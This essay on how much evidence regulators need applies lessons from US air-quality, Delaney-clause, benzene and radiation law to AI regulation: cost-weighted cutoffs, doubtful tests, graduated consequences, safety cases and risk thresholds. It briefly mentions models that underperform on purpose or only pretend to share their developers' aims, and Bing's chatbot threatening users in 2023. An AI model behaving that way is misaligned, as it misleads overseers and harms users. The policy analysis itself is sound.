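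However, the court also held that EPA can revise a standard between the five-year reviews without repeating the "thorough review". That lets EPA respond quickly to new studies, but it may also make it easier for the current EPA to reopen the limit, as the law firm Bracewell (2026) noted. The states that oppose the limit similarly complain in their petition to the Supreme Court that the ruling gives changing policy views too much weight.

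The limit was still in force in mid-November 2026. In July, a district court ordered EPA to decide by 6 February 2027 which areas fail to meet it. Jones reports that EPA began that process in October while saying it did not think the standard should be implemented. The Supreme Court had not announced whether it would hear the two petitions before it.

### The Delaney clause

The Delaney clause forbids the FDA to approve a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. It makes no exception for small amounts. Congress added it to food law in 1958, when nobody could say what dose of a carcinogen was safe. The clause rests on the theory that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will also cause it in people, and that no dose is low enough to ignore.

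In 1958, chemists could typically detect residues at about one part per million, so a rule of "none" meant "none that an instrument can find", which was workable. By the 1980s they could detect many substances at one part per billion or less, which made the rule at least a thousand times stricter even though no one had learned that the chemicals were more dangerous. Laboratories were also testing many more chemicals at high doses in animals, and a substantial share of those chemicals caused tumours.

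Regulators tried to add an exception for trivial risks. FDA approved two colourings after estimating a lifetime cancer risk of at most 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were tiny but held that Congress had left FDA no discretion to ignore them.

EPA could weigh risks against benefits when it limited pesticide residues on raw crops. But if processing concentrated a residue above the raw-crop limit, the residue legally counted as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied. A tomato might therefore be legal to sell fresh but illegal to process into paste. The clause could also block a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while a more dangerous older one stayed in use. The National Research Council called this the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. EPA tried to exempt negligible risks,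 but another appeals court stopped it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney clause in the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed without a vote against it. EPA must now find "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to a pesticide. It must also add a tenfold safety margin for children unless reliable data support a different one. The Act gave EPA ten years to re-examine all existing limits. The law no longer relies on one account of how chemicals cause cancer, so EPA can use a safe dose for chemicals that have one and a straight-line estimate of risk for those that don't seem to.

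The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA revoked its approval of the colouring Red No. 3 because it causes tumours in male rats, although the agency said the hormonal process responsible does not occur in humans. Defenders of the clause could argue that a flat ban is easy to enforce and that companies can't weaken it with optimistic risk estimates. That argument was strong in 1958, when risk estimates barely existed. It weakened as the estimates improved, but the statute did not let regulators use them.

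### What an agency has to prove

American courts have answered this question differently depending on the words of each statute.

In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), manufacturers of lead additives challenged EPA's order to reduce the lead in petrol. The law let EPA act if emissions "will endanger" public health. The manufacturers said EPA had to prove that lead from petrol had actually harmed people, which was nearly impossible because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint. The D.C. Circuit ruled for EPA by five votes to four. It held that danger means a risk of harm, so either a small chance of grave injury or a large chance of lesser injury can count. EPA had to show a significant risk and could not rely on a guess, but it could use studies that were individually inconclusive if it explained how they supported its conclusion together. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977 by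 changing the test to whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a stricter workplace limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1, although most of the evidence came from workers exposed to far more than 10. OSHA reasoned that no dose of a carcinogen was known to be safe, so it should set the lowest feasible limit. Four of the five justices in the majority held that OSHA must first show that workers more likely than not face a significant risk at the existing limit. They suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death is clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. They did not require certainty, and they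 allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

OSHA issued the same limit of 1 part per million again in 1987. This time it estimated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that the new limit would reduce this to about 10. The requirement could therefore be met, but workers waited seven more years for the protection.

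*Lead Industries Association v. EPA* (1980) concerned EPA's limit on lead in outdoor air. EPA wanted 99.5% of children to have less than 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which it thought lead began to interfere significantly with the making of red blood cells. Because blood lead levels vary among children, that meant an average of 15. EPA attributed 12 of the 15 to sources other than air, leaving 3 for air. Each microgram of lead in a cubic metre of air added about 2 to a child's blood level, so EPA set the limit at 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5 µg/m³.

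The lead industry argued that EPA could act only against effects that doctors recognised as clearly harmful. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because a regulator that waits for certainty about harm leaves no margin of safety. EPA had to give a reasoned basis for the limit it chose, but it could decide whether to be cautious at each step or add a margin at the end. It could not consider cost, because Congress had told it to set the limit based on health.

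The Supreme Court confirmed that last point in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a challenge to the 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles. Both pollutants seem to do some harm at any concentration above zero. Industry groups therefore argued that "requisite to protect the public health" gave EPA no principle for choosing one number over another, and that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to make law. The Court unanimously disagreed. It read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that Congress did not have to say exactly how much harm was too much. EPA must justify a limit on health grounds alone, and states can consider costs later, when they decide how to meet it.

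The ruling leaves unclear how EPA should choose a limit if every concentration does some harm. Only zero would then protect everyone completely, and EPA has never chosen zero, so something besides the measured health effects must determine the limit. In practice, EPA has relied on how confident scientists are about the harm at each level, which explains why so much of the argument over 9 and 12 was about study averages.

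The two Supreme Court cases also show that what a regulator must prove before acting depends heavily on how its statute is drafted. OSHA and EPA both faced pollutants with no known safe dose. OSHA had to prove a significant risk before it could act, while EPA had a duty from the start to leave a margin of safety.

### Radiation and the straight line

Most radiation limits depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, all the way down to zero. A common estimate is that 100 rem (a unit of dose adjusted for biological effect) raises a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer by about 5 percentage points. Under the model, 1 rem raises it by 0.05 points. An average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural and medical sources, and US law limits nuclear workers to 5 rem a year.

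The model is disputed mainly because researchers can't test it directly at low doses. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, according to a figure quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework*. Against that background, a study would need about 80,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of 10 rem, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. For 1 rem it would need about 8 million per group, because a tenth of the dose takes a hundred times as many people. Even then, a slight difference in smoking between the groups could hide the effect or produce a false one.

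Researchers have instead drawn a line through data from higher doses, especially from survivors of the atomic bombs. The commission adopted the model in 1991 as a policy for acting under uncertainty. It acknowledged that nobody had firmly established what happens at very low doses, but it saw no convincing evidence of a safe threshold.

The best recent evidence for the model comes from nuclear workers, who receive small doses over many years. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports that two large studies have so far found a linear link between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. One of them, INWORKS, covers about 310,000 workers in France, Britain and the United States. Its 2023 analysis found that deaths from solid cancers rose by 52% per 100 rem, and about twice as steeply at doses under 10 rem. The low-dose estimate is imprecise,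 but a safe threshold in that range would tend to make the slope shallower.

Sceptics point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may adapt to low doses, which the straight-line model ignores. They also cite places with high natural radiation, such as Kerala, India, where a study of about 70,000 people found no excess cancer. But the model predicts an effect so small that the study could easily have missed it. Some sceptics even argue that low doses are beneficial. The commission rejected three petitions based on that idea in 2021, finding no compelling evidence for it and no support from the main scientific advisory bodies. On present evidence, the straight-line model seems a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that it holds at a fraction of a rem.

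In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider both the model and a principle based on it, that operators keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA requires operators to make reasonable efforts to reduce doses even when they are already below the legal limit. In July 2026 the commission proposed to keep the model and drop ALARA. It said the science behind its standards was sound but that people had applied them "without a reasonable stopping point", at high cost and with inconsistent enforcement.

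The replacement would attach specific duties to specific doses. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), employers would have to train workers who may receive more than 0.1 rem a year and monitor those who may receive more than 0.5. Below 5 rem, an operator could refuse further precautions as too expensive, and the proposal gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost. That figure depends on the straight line between dose and risk, because spending anything to avoid low doses would make no sense if they were harmless. If each rem adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk of death, 2,000 person-rem would cause one expected death, so the commission is valuing the prevention of a death at about $10.4 million.

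The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the dose limits are not changing. The annual figures would stay the same, but the proposal would let workers exceed some of them if they remain within multi-year limits, and would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) objects that the commission confirmed the science while weakening the protections. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Comment NRC ALARA review process* supports dropping ALARA but calls for an independent body to hear the best cases for and against the model by a fixed deadline. According to McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026), the commission expected to finish its rule within months, and the Energy Department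 had already stopped using ALARA.

### Why some limits lasted

The particle standards lasted largely because Congress set the goal and let EPA choose what to measure and what limit to set. When researchers concluded that fine particles mattered most, EPA could change what it measured without asking Congress to change the law. Under the Delaney clause, FDA had to ban an additive that caused tumours in rats even if its scientists concluded that the tumours were irrelevant to people.

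It also helped when regulators wrote down how they derived a limit from the evidence. Anyone who disagreed with the 1978 lead limit could say which step was wrong, and EPA could replace that step and recalculate. A written record also makes it harder to change a limit for purely political reasons. The 2024 Administrator persuaded the court by explaining where the new analysis differed from the 2020 one. When EPA later asked the same court to cancel the 2024 limit, it relied on legal arguments and offered no new assessment of the science.

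A rule also needs to make clear when people have done enough to comply. The Delaney clause's effective limit kept falling as instruments improved, and ALARA left operators and inspectors to argue over what was reasonable. ALARA still lasted fifty years, and its critics succeeded only when a president wanted to build reactors faster. Its long survival suggests that a vague duty can work for decades alongside a firm numerical limit.

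A limit that survives a legal challenge is not necessarily a good one. EPA began its calculation of the limit on lead in air by treating 30 micrograms per decilitre as the most lead a child's blood could safely contain. By 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had lowered its own level of concern to 10, which undercut that starting point. The law required EPA to review the limit every five years, but it stayed at 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre until 2008, when EPA cut it to 0.15. A court had set the schedule for that decision after environmental groups sued over the missed reviews.

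## Deciding how strong a consequence the evidence can carry

American courts let EPA act on a reasonable expectation of danger but required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. An AI regulator can't determine from either standard how likely a hazard must be to justify a particular restriction. That depends on how much harm would come from restricting a safe model and how much from missing a dangerous one.

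### Weighing two mistakes

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to restrict a model that is either hazardous or safe enough. Let p be the probability that the model is hazardous. Restricting a safe model is a false alarm, which causes a loss c, made up of lost sales and the good the model would have done. Leaving a hazardous model unrestricted is a missed hazard, which causes an extra loss L that a restriction would have prevented.

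A restriction is a mistake only if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Leaving the model alone is a mistake only if it is hazardous, so the expected cost is pL. The regulator should restrict when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

> p > c / (c + L)

If a missed hazard is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it is five times as bad, the cutoff is 1/6, or about 16.7%. The regulator needs only the ratio of L to c, but must still estimate it, for instance from data on past attacks.

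The regulator can also test the model before deciding. Before testing, it thinks that 10% of models like this one are hazardous. The test is positive for 80% of hazardous models and negative for 70% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are hazardous, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 900 safe models, 270 also test positive. A positive result means a 22.9% chance of hazard (80 out of 350), and a negative one means 3.1% (20 out of 650). At either cutoff, the regulator should restrict a model that tests positive and clear one that tests negative.

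### When the test itself is in doubt

Suppose critics then argue that the test measures only general test-taking skill, and the regulator puts the chance that they are right at 50%. If they are right, 35% of models test positive whether or not they are hazardous. A working test also produces 35% positives overall (350 out of 1,000), so a model's result doesn't help the regulator judge whether the test works, and the regulator can average the two possibilities. After a positive result, the chance of hazard is halfway between 22.9% and the original 10%, or 16.4%. After a negative result, it is halfway between 3.1% and 10%, or 6.5%.

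| Result | Chance of hazard if the test works | Chance of hazard at even odds | Decision if L = 20c (cutoff 4.8%) | Decision if L = 5c (cutoff 16.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 22.9% | 16.4% | Restrict in both cases | Doubt changes "restrict" to "clear" |
| Negative | 3.1% | 6.5% | Doubt changes "clear" to "restrict" | Clear in both cases |

Doubt about a measure moves the regulator's estimate back towards the original 10%, and so towards the decision they would have made without a test. This can favour or oppose a restriction, depending on L. When L is 20c, doubt means that a negative result is no longer enough to clear the model, but when L is 5c, it means that a positive result is no longer enough to justify a restriction.

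A company may argue that it can't be restricted because a test is unproven, while a campaigner argues that the company's system can't be released for the same reason. The company is assuming that the original risk was below the cutoff and the campaigner that it was above, but they may not notice this disagreement if they argue only about the test.

The decision also depends on how much the regulator doubts the test. When L is 20c, a negative result is no longer enough to clear the model once the regulator's confidence in the test falls below about 76%. A positive result is no longer enough to justify a restriction when L is 5c and confidence is below about 52%, so a regulator with 50% confidence would be just short of the threshold.

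The starting figure of 10% is the easiest part to attack, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to base it on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a passage from *AI Snake Oil* in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call estimates of the risk from human-level AI "not meaningful" for this reason. But a regulator who releases a model is still taking a position on how likely a hazard is. If L is 20c, releasing the model only makes sense if the chance of hazard is below 4.8%.

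People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the starting figure. If L is 20c and everyone trusts the test, its result determines the decision for any starting figure between about 1.8% and 14.9%. Someone who starts at 3% and someone who starts at 12% should both restrict after a positive result and clear after a negative one.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide whether it is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or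 rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do about it. In AI testing, testers would report 16.4% and an official would compare it with the cutoff. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted that the evidence supports that figure.

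In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas found value judgments even earlier in the process. Pathologists studying whether dioxin causes cancer counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Counting every doubtful slide as a tumour raises more false alarms, while counting them all as healthy misses more hazards. A biologist who grades a model's half-correct laboratory advice faces the same choice. The test in the example catches 80% of hazardous models and clears 70% of safe ones partly because of how someone decided to score borderline answers.

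Douglas later argued that values can affect how much evidence someone demands but can't serve as evidence. The prospect of a terrible outcome is a reason to demand less evidence, but it doesn't make the outcome more likely.

The developer is badly placed to set the cutoff, because it bears most of the loss from a false alarm and only part of the loss from a disaster. Suppose L is 20c for society, but the company would bear only a tenth of it. For the company, L is then 2c and the cutoff is 33%, so it would release a model even after a positive result from a test that everyone trusts. Yet under an earlier Anthropic policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" about whether a model was below a threshold. They had to tell the board and an outside trust about a decision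 to proceed, but did not need permission from either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

Regulators are biased toward caution, since the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices the benefits they delay. It is probably best for elected lawmakers to set the ratio of L to c, or at least the principle for choosing it, and for the regulator to publish the figure it uses. Testers should report probabilities and explain how they handled borderline cases. Anyone who objects to a decision can then tell whether they disagree with the science or with the values behind it.

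### A ladder of consequences

So far the regulator has had only two options, but most rules offer several. Here they are in order of severity, with the evidence that would normally support each:

| Consequence | Evidence that can normally support it | How easy it is to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A rough proxy, such as training compute | Very easy, unless confidential information leaks |
| Further testing | One worrying score on a test with an unproven link to harm | Easy, though the delay has a cost |
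| Safeguards | Different kinds of test that agree, and a plausible path from the ability to the harm | Usually easy, since a developer can relax a filter |
| Limited release | Results on tasks close to the harm, such as a laboratory trial with novices | Fairly easy, though excluded users lose out in the meantime |
| Halt | Strong evidence of a hazard, and good reason to think that milder measures would not contain it | Disputed |

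The evidence in the middle column is a default, and a larger L justifies every consequence on weaker evidence. The regulator also needs to consider how easily people could undo a decision to do nothing. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator can reasonably delay that release on weaker evidence than it would need to restrict a model that runs only on the company's servers. The regulator can also allow a limited release on the condition that the company collects better evidence, much as accelerated approval does for drugs.

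To see how the rule works with several options, suppose a missed hazard does 100 units of harm. The harms and benefits in this table are invented, and each consequence includes the ones above it.

| Consequence | Cost if the model is safe | Loss prevented if it is hazardous | Chance of hazard that justifies moving up from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.01 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Further testing | 0.1 | 5 | 2.2% |
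| Safeguards | 1 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Limited release | 5 | 70 | 11.8% |
| Halt | 20 | 95 | 37.5% |

The last column applies the same formula to each extra step. Limited release costs 4 units more than safeguards and prevents 30 units more loss, so its cutoff is 4 / (4 + 30), or 11.8%. A halt beats doing nothing above 17.4%, but it beats limited release only above 37.5%. Comparing a halt only with doing nothing is therefore not enough to justify it, because limited release may still be better.

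The middle options also make the dispute over the test less important. After a positive result, the chance of hazard is 22.9% if the regulator trusts the test and 16.4% if it doesn't, and both figures lead to limited release. After a negative result, the chance is 3.1% or 6.5%, and both lead to safeguards. With other figures, doubt about the test could still change the decision, but often by only one step.

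Further testing is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. In the earlier simple choice between restricting and clearing, with L at 5c and a positive result from the doubtful test, a study that settled whether the test works would reduce the expected cost of the decision from 0.82c to 0.64c. The study is therefore worth up to about 0.19c. If L were 20c, the regulator would restrict the model whatever the study found, so the study would be worth nothing for this decision.

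### Can a halt be undone?

People who disagree about halting AI development often disagree about c. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Katja Grace, 2026) argues that the stakes of over-regulating AI are tiny compared with those of under-regulating it. Grace also sees little risk that a society that stopped would take an extremely long time to start again. On this view, L is far larger than c, and c is mostly temporary.

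Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a "blunder" to halt progress and resume later in a worse position, and prefers to adjust the speed of development. If a rival catches up during the halt, lifting it does not restore the lead, so c is permanent. These views could both be right about different halts, since a two-week stop by one company does little harm, while a two-year national stop might change which country leads.

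Careful design can lower c. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a unilateral pause in which a company stops training, moves its staff to safety research and products, and resumes if rivals don't follow. The company loses some time but keeps its researchers and can still earn money.

A measure that imposes little burden may also achieve little. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it work on improving later ones, and it has moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout a period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The later training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both figures are medians from a forecasting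 model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that drafters should estimate what a measure prevents as carefully as the burden it imposes.

### Acting on proxies now

Casper and colleagues argue that people who demand strong evidence before any AI regulation confuse two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence.

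Casper and colleagues defend compute thresholds for duties such as registering a model, because a company wrongly covered by the threshold only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. For substantive rules, they want careful cost-benefit analysis and adaptable criteria, although they accept that compute or cost may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well.

With the invented figures above, reporting is worthwhile whenever the chance of hazard is above 1%, and even a trusted negative result leaves that chance at 3.1%. So the regulator can require a report without first settling whether the test is any good.

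Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. They point out that without these measures, companies have good reasons not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn that such documents can lose them a case. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023.

The argument is weaker for the more expensive measures on the list, such as an outside risk assessment, which costs far more than a registration form. Casper and colleagues respond that leading developers have already promised many of these measures. Information also prevents harm only if someone acts on it, so unread reports aren't worth even a trivial cost.

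Their opponents have a point about burdensome rules. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt highly committal policy. Under the formula, a larger c does require stronger evidence, but a larger L lowers that requirement, and a standard based only on how committal a policy is doesn't account for L.

### Requiring developers to state their assumptions

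Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would make developers list and justify everything they assume when they use tests to argue that a model is safe. For a model that already exists, the developer has to assume that:

1. testers have considered every relevant way it could cause harm;
2. a model that fails the test tasks could not do the dangerous task some other way;
3. testers have drawn out its full ability.

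Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because testers can work with experts and use versions of the model with fewer restrictions than the public version. They currently see no way to justify all three for a model acting on its own, since it might find a method people have not thought of, or do badly on purpose.

Forecasts about future models need further assumptions. Companies often test for an early warning sign, such as a simpler ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This works only if the simpler ability does come first, and if the gap is long enough for someone to notice and stop. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet show that either condition holds.

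Outside experts would review the list. Development would have to stop if they found the justifications inadequate or if the tests revealed unacceptable danger. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

Under this proposal, an unproven test always counts against the developer. That is correct when the risk before testing is already above the cutoff, as in the example where L is 20c, but it would be wrong for a model that nobody had much reason to fear. Because Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, their rule would probably stop a lot of work immediately. Someone who rejects that outcome could keep the published list and attach a milder consequence, such as further testing, to a weak justification.

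The Carnegie Endowment (2024) was more tolerant of unfinished methods. It suggested that critics focus less on companies' lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list and eventually resolve the main open questions. This gives companies a reason to be candid, but a company can revise its framework every month without resolving the most important question.

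### Reducing the damage instead

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they put less weight on restricting access to them. They also want to reform the institutions that have to adapt.

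Both parts of this view change the calculation. If attackers could get three-quarters of the same help from another model, restricting this one would prevent a loss of 5c instead of 20c, and the cutoff would rise from 4.8% to 16.7%. If better defences halved L from 20c to 10c, the cutoff would rise to 9.1%. A negative result from the doubtful test, which leaves a 6.5% chance of hazard, would then be enough to clear the model. Better defences also help protect against dangerous models that the tests miss.

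Its main weakness is that it takes time. Anthropic (2026), which also wants governments to invest in resilience, notes that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build. A regulator deciding about a model this month must use the current L.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the evidence that AI will soon automate its own research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Their policy advice doesn't depend on this finding, but they plan to repeat the trials as models improve, to get early warning if the results change.

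### Letting government block a model

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes several ways for a government to block or deter unsafe releases. The rules would apply to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research.

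Under the main option, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

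The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Only the fourth violation requires anyone to conclude that a model is dangerous. The agency could establish the first three from documents and interviews, even while scientists still disagreed about the tests.

Anthropic suggests several ways to limit this power. The agency might have to ask a court to impose each penalty. In an emergency it could act first, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A reversible order like that can rest on weaker evidence, because a mistaken order does less harm if it expires automatically.

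Another option would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. This guards against arbitrary decisions, but the evaluator would then make the value judgment about what counts as a "significant" risk, and a developer would want to choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A law should also define "significant", preferably with a number.

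By November, Amodei wanted governments to have the power, under a well-defined process, to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects judgments to be contested under any process because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still supports giving governments this power, arguing that companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

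### Requiring a safety case

Crossing a threshold can also oblige the developer to present a safety case before going further. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, company frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes a stricter version for a single national or international project, whose technical teams would have to persuade its board at each preset threshold.

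This design suits disputed measures because the test only has to pick out the models that need a safety argument. Suppose the doubtful test comes back positive, leaving a 16.4% chance that the model is hazardous. If L is 20c, the developer must bring that chance below 4.8%, which requires evidence about four times as likely to turn up if the model is safe as if it is hazardous.

Engineers have long made such arguments for other systems. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, describes how they start at the beginning of development, define the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions. They usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. This approach is awkward for a general-purpose model, because people use it under almost any conditions and some will try to misuse it. *Clear,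 Compelling Arguments* (2026) tries to adapt the engineers' methods, with a worked case about weapons-related capabilities and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on this design to control the speed of AI development. Westover argues that it blocks only dangerous releases, while thieves could steal a company's research methods even if the company never released a dangerous model. It may also act too late, because a company that plans to slow down only when danger is near may take longer to do so than it expected. The design could also discourage companies from running tests in which a model might misbehave.

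Drafters can meet part of this objection by moving the trigger earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as for commercial releases. But a safety case for one model wouldn't protect research ideas that apply to all models, so the law would need separate security rules.

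Westover's second and most serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concedes that watertight cases may not be possible for very advanced models before they are trained, but still says the project should apply the standard strictly. On that view, a developer that can't make the case can't proceed. Westover doubts that auditors would resist commercial and political pressure, and expects them to approve weak arguments.

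In this example, how much an approval lowers the chance of hazard depends on the auditor's accuracy. Suppose an auditor approves 90% of safety cases for safe models and 50% of safety cases for hazardous ones. Approval then lowers the chance that a model is hazardous from 16.4% to only 9.8%, about twice the 4.8% cutoff. To get below the cutoff, the auditor could approve no more than about 23% of the cases for hazardous models. Nobody has measured these rates for AI auditors, and Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A regulator could estimate the rates by giving auditors safety cases with planted flaws.

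The third objection is that auditors without a clear standard could favour some companies over others. Anthropic's proposal would hold equally capable models to the same standards and give developers a fast appeal to the courts. These rules would help with open favouritism, but judges can't compare two decisions well when nobody agrees on what a good safety case looks like.

Westover's last objection is that a halt could go on too long, delaying AI's benefits or letting an adversary get ahead. Westover considers this a smaller problem and wants tighter limits overall. One suggested stopgap would bar companies from using any model for AI research until six months after making it. For significantly more capable models, Amodei suggests a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

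A regulator can set a fixed wait without deciding whether a particular model is dangerous, which avoids most of the measurement problem. But the wait imposes c on every model it covers, including the safe ones. The argument for it is strongest when L is so large that the regulator would restrict the model after either test result. If the cutoff lies between the two results, a safety case can spare some safe models the delay, provided the auditor is strict enough.

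## Setting the level and the safety margin

A regulator who has chosen a test and a consequence still has to pick the score at which the consequence applies. The score should depend on how much harm people will tolerate, but a test doesn't measure harm. Someone has to work out which score corresponds to the tolerable amount, then set the trigger lower to allow for measurement error and for progress before the next test.

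### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given size. American aviation rules, for example, allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm people care about. Risk thresholds also put different dangers in the same units, so a regulator is less likely to accidentally be far stricter about one than another. And a company that commits to a limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

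The main drawback is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps of an attack, which makes it harder to skew the overall estimate.

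They therefore recommend using risk thresholds indirectly. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models how a capability could lead to harm, and finds the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. It then bases its decisions mainly on that capability threshold. Even here, the risk estimate should be only one consideration among several.

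Most companies have skipped the first step. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they still use capability as a proxy for risk. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a size but no probability, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the company a score of 10% for quantifying its risk tolerance. Some companies have quantified part of a threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the coding company Magic uses a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs. OpenAI's 2023 draft used a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped that measure.

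### Choosing the tolerable harm

Other industries don't share a single risk threshold that could be adopted for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

The right figure also depends on how many dangers it covers. American space regulators allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three launch hazards, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. A government that tolerates $1 billion a year in harm from all misuse of AI can't allow the full $1 billion from cyberattacks alone, or from each company.

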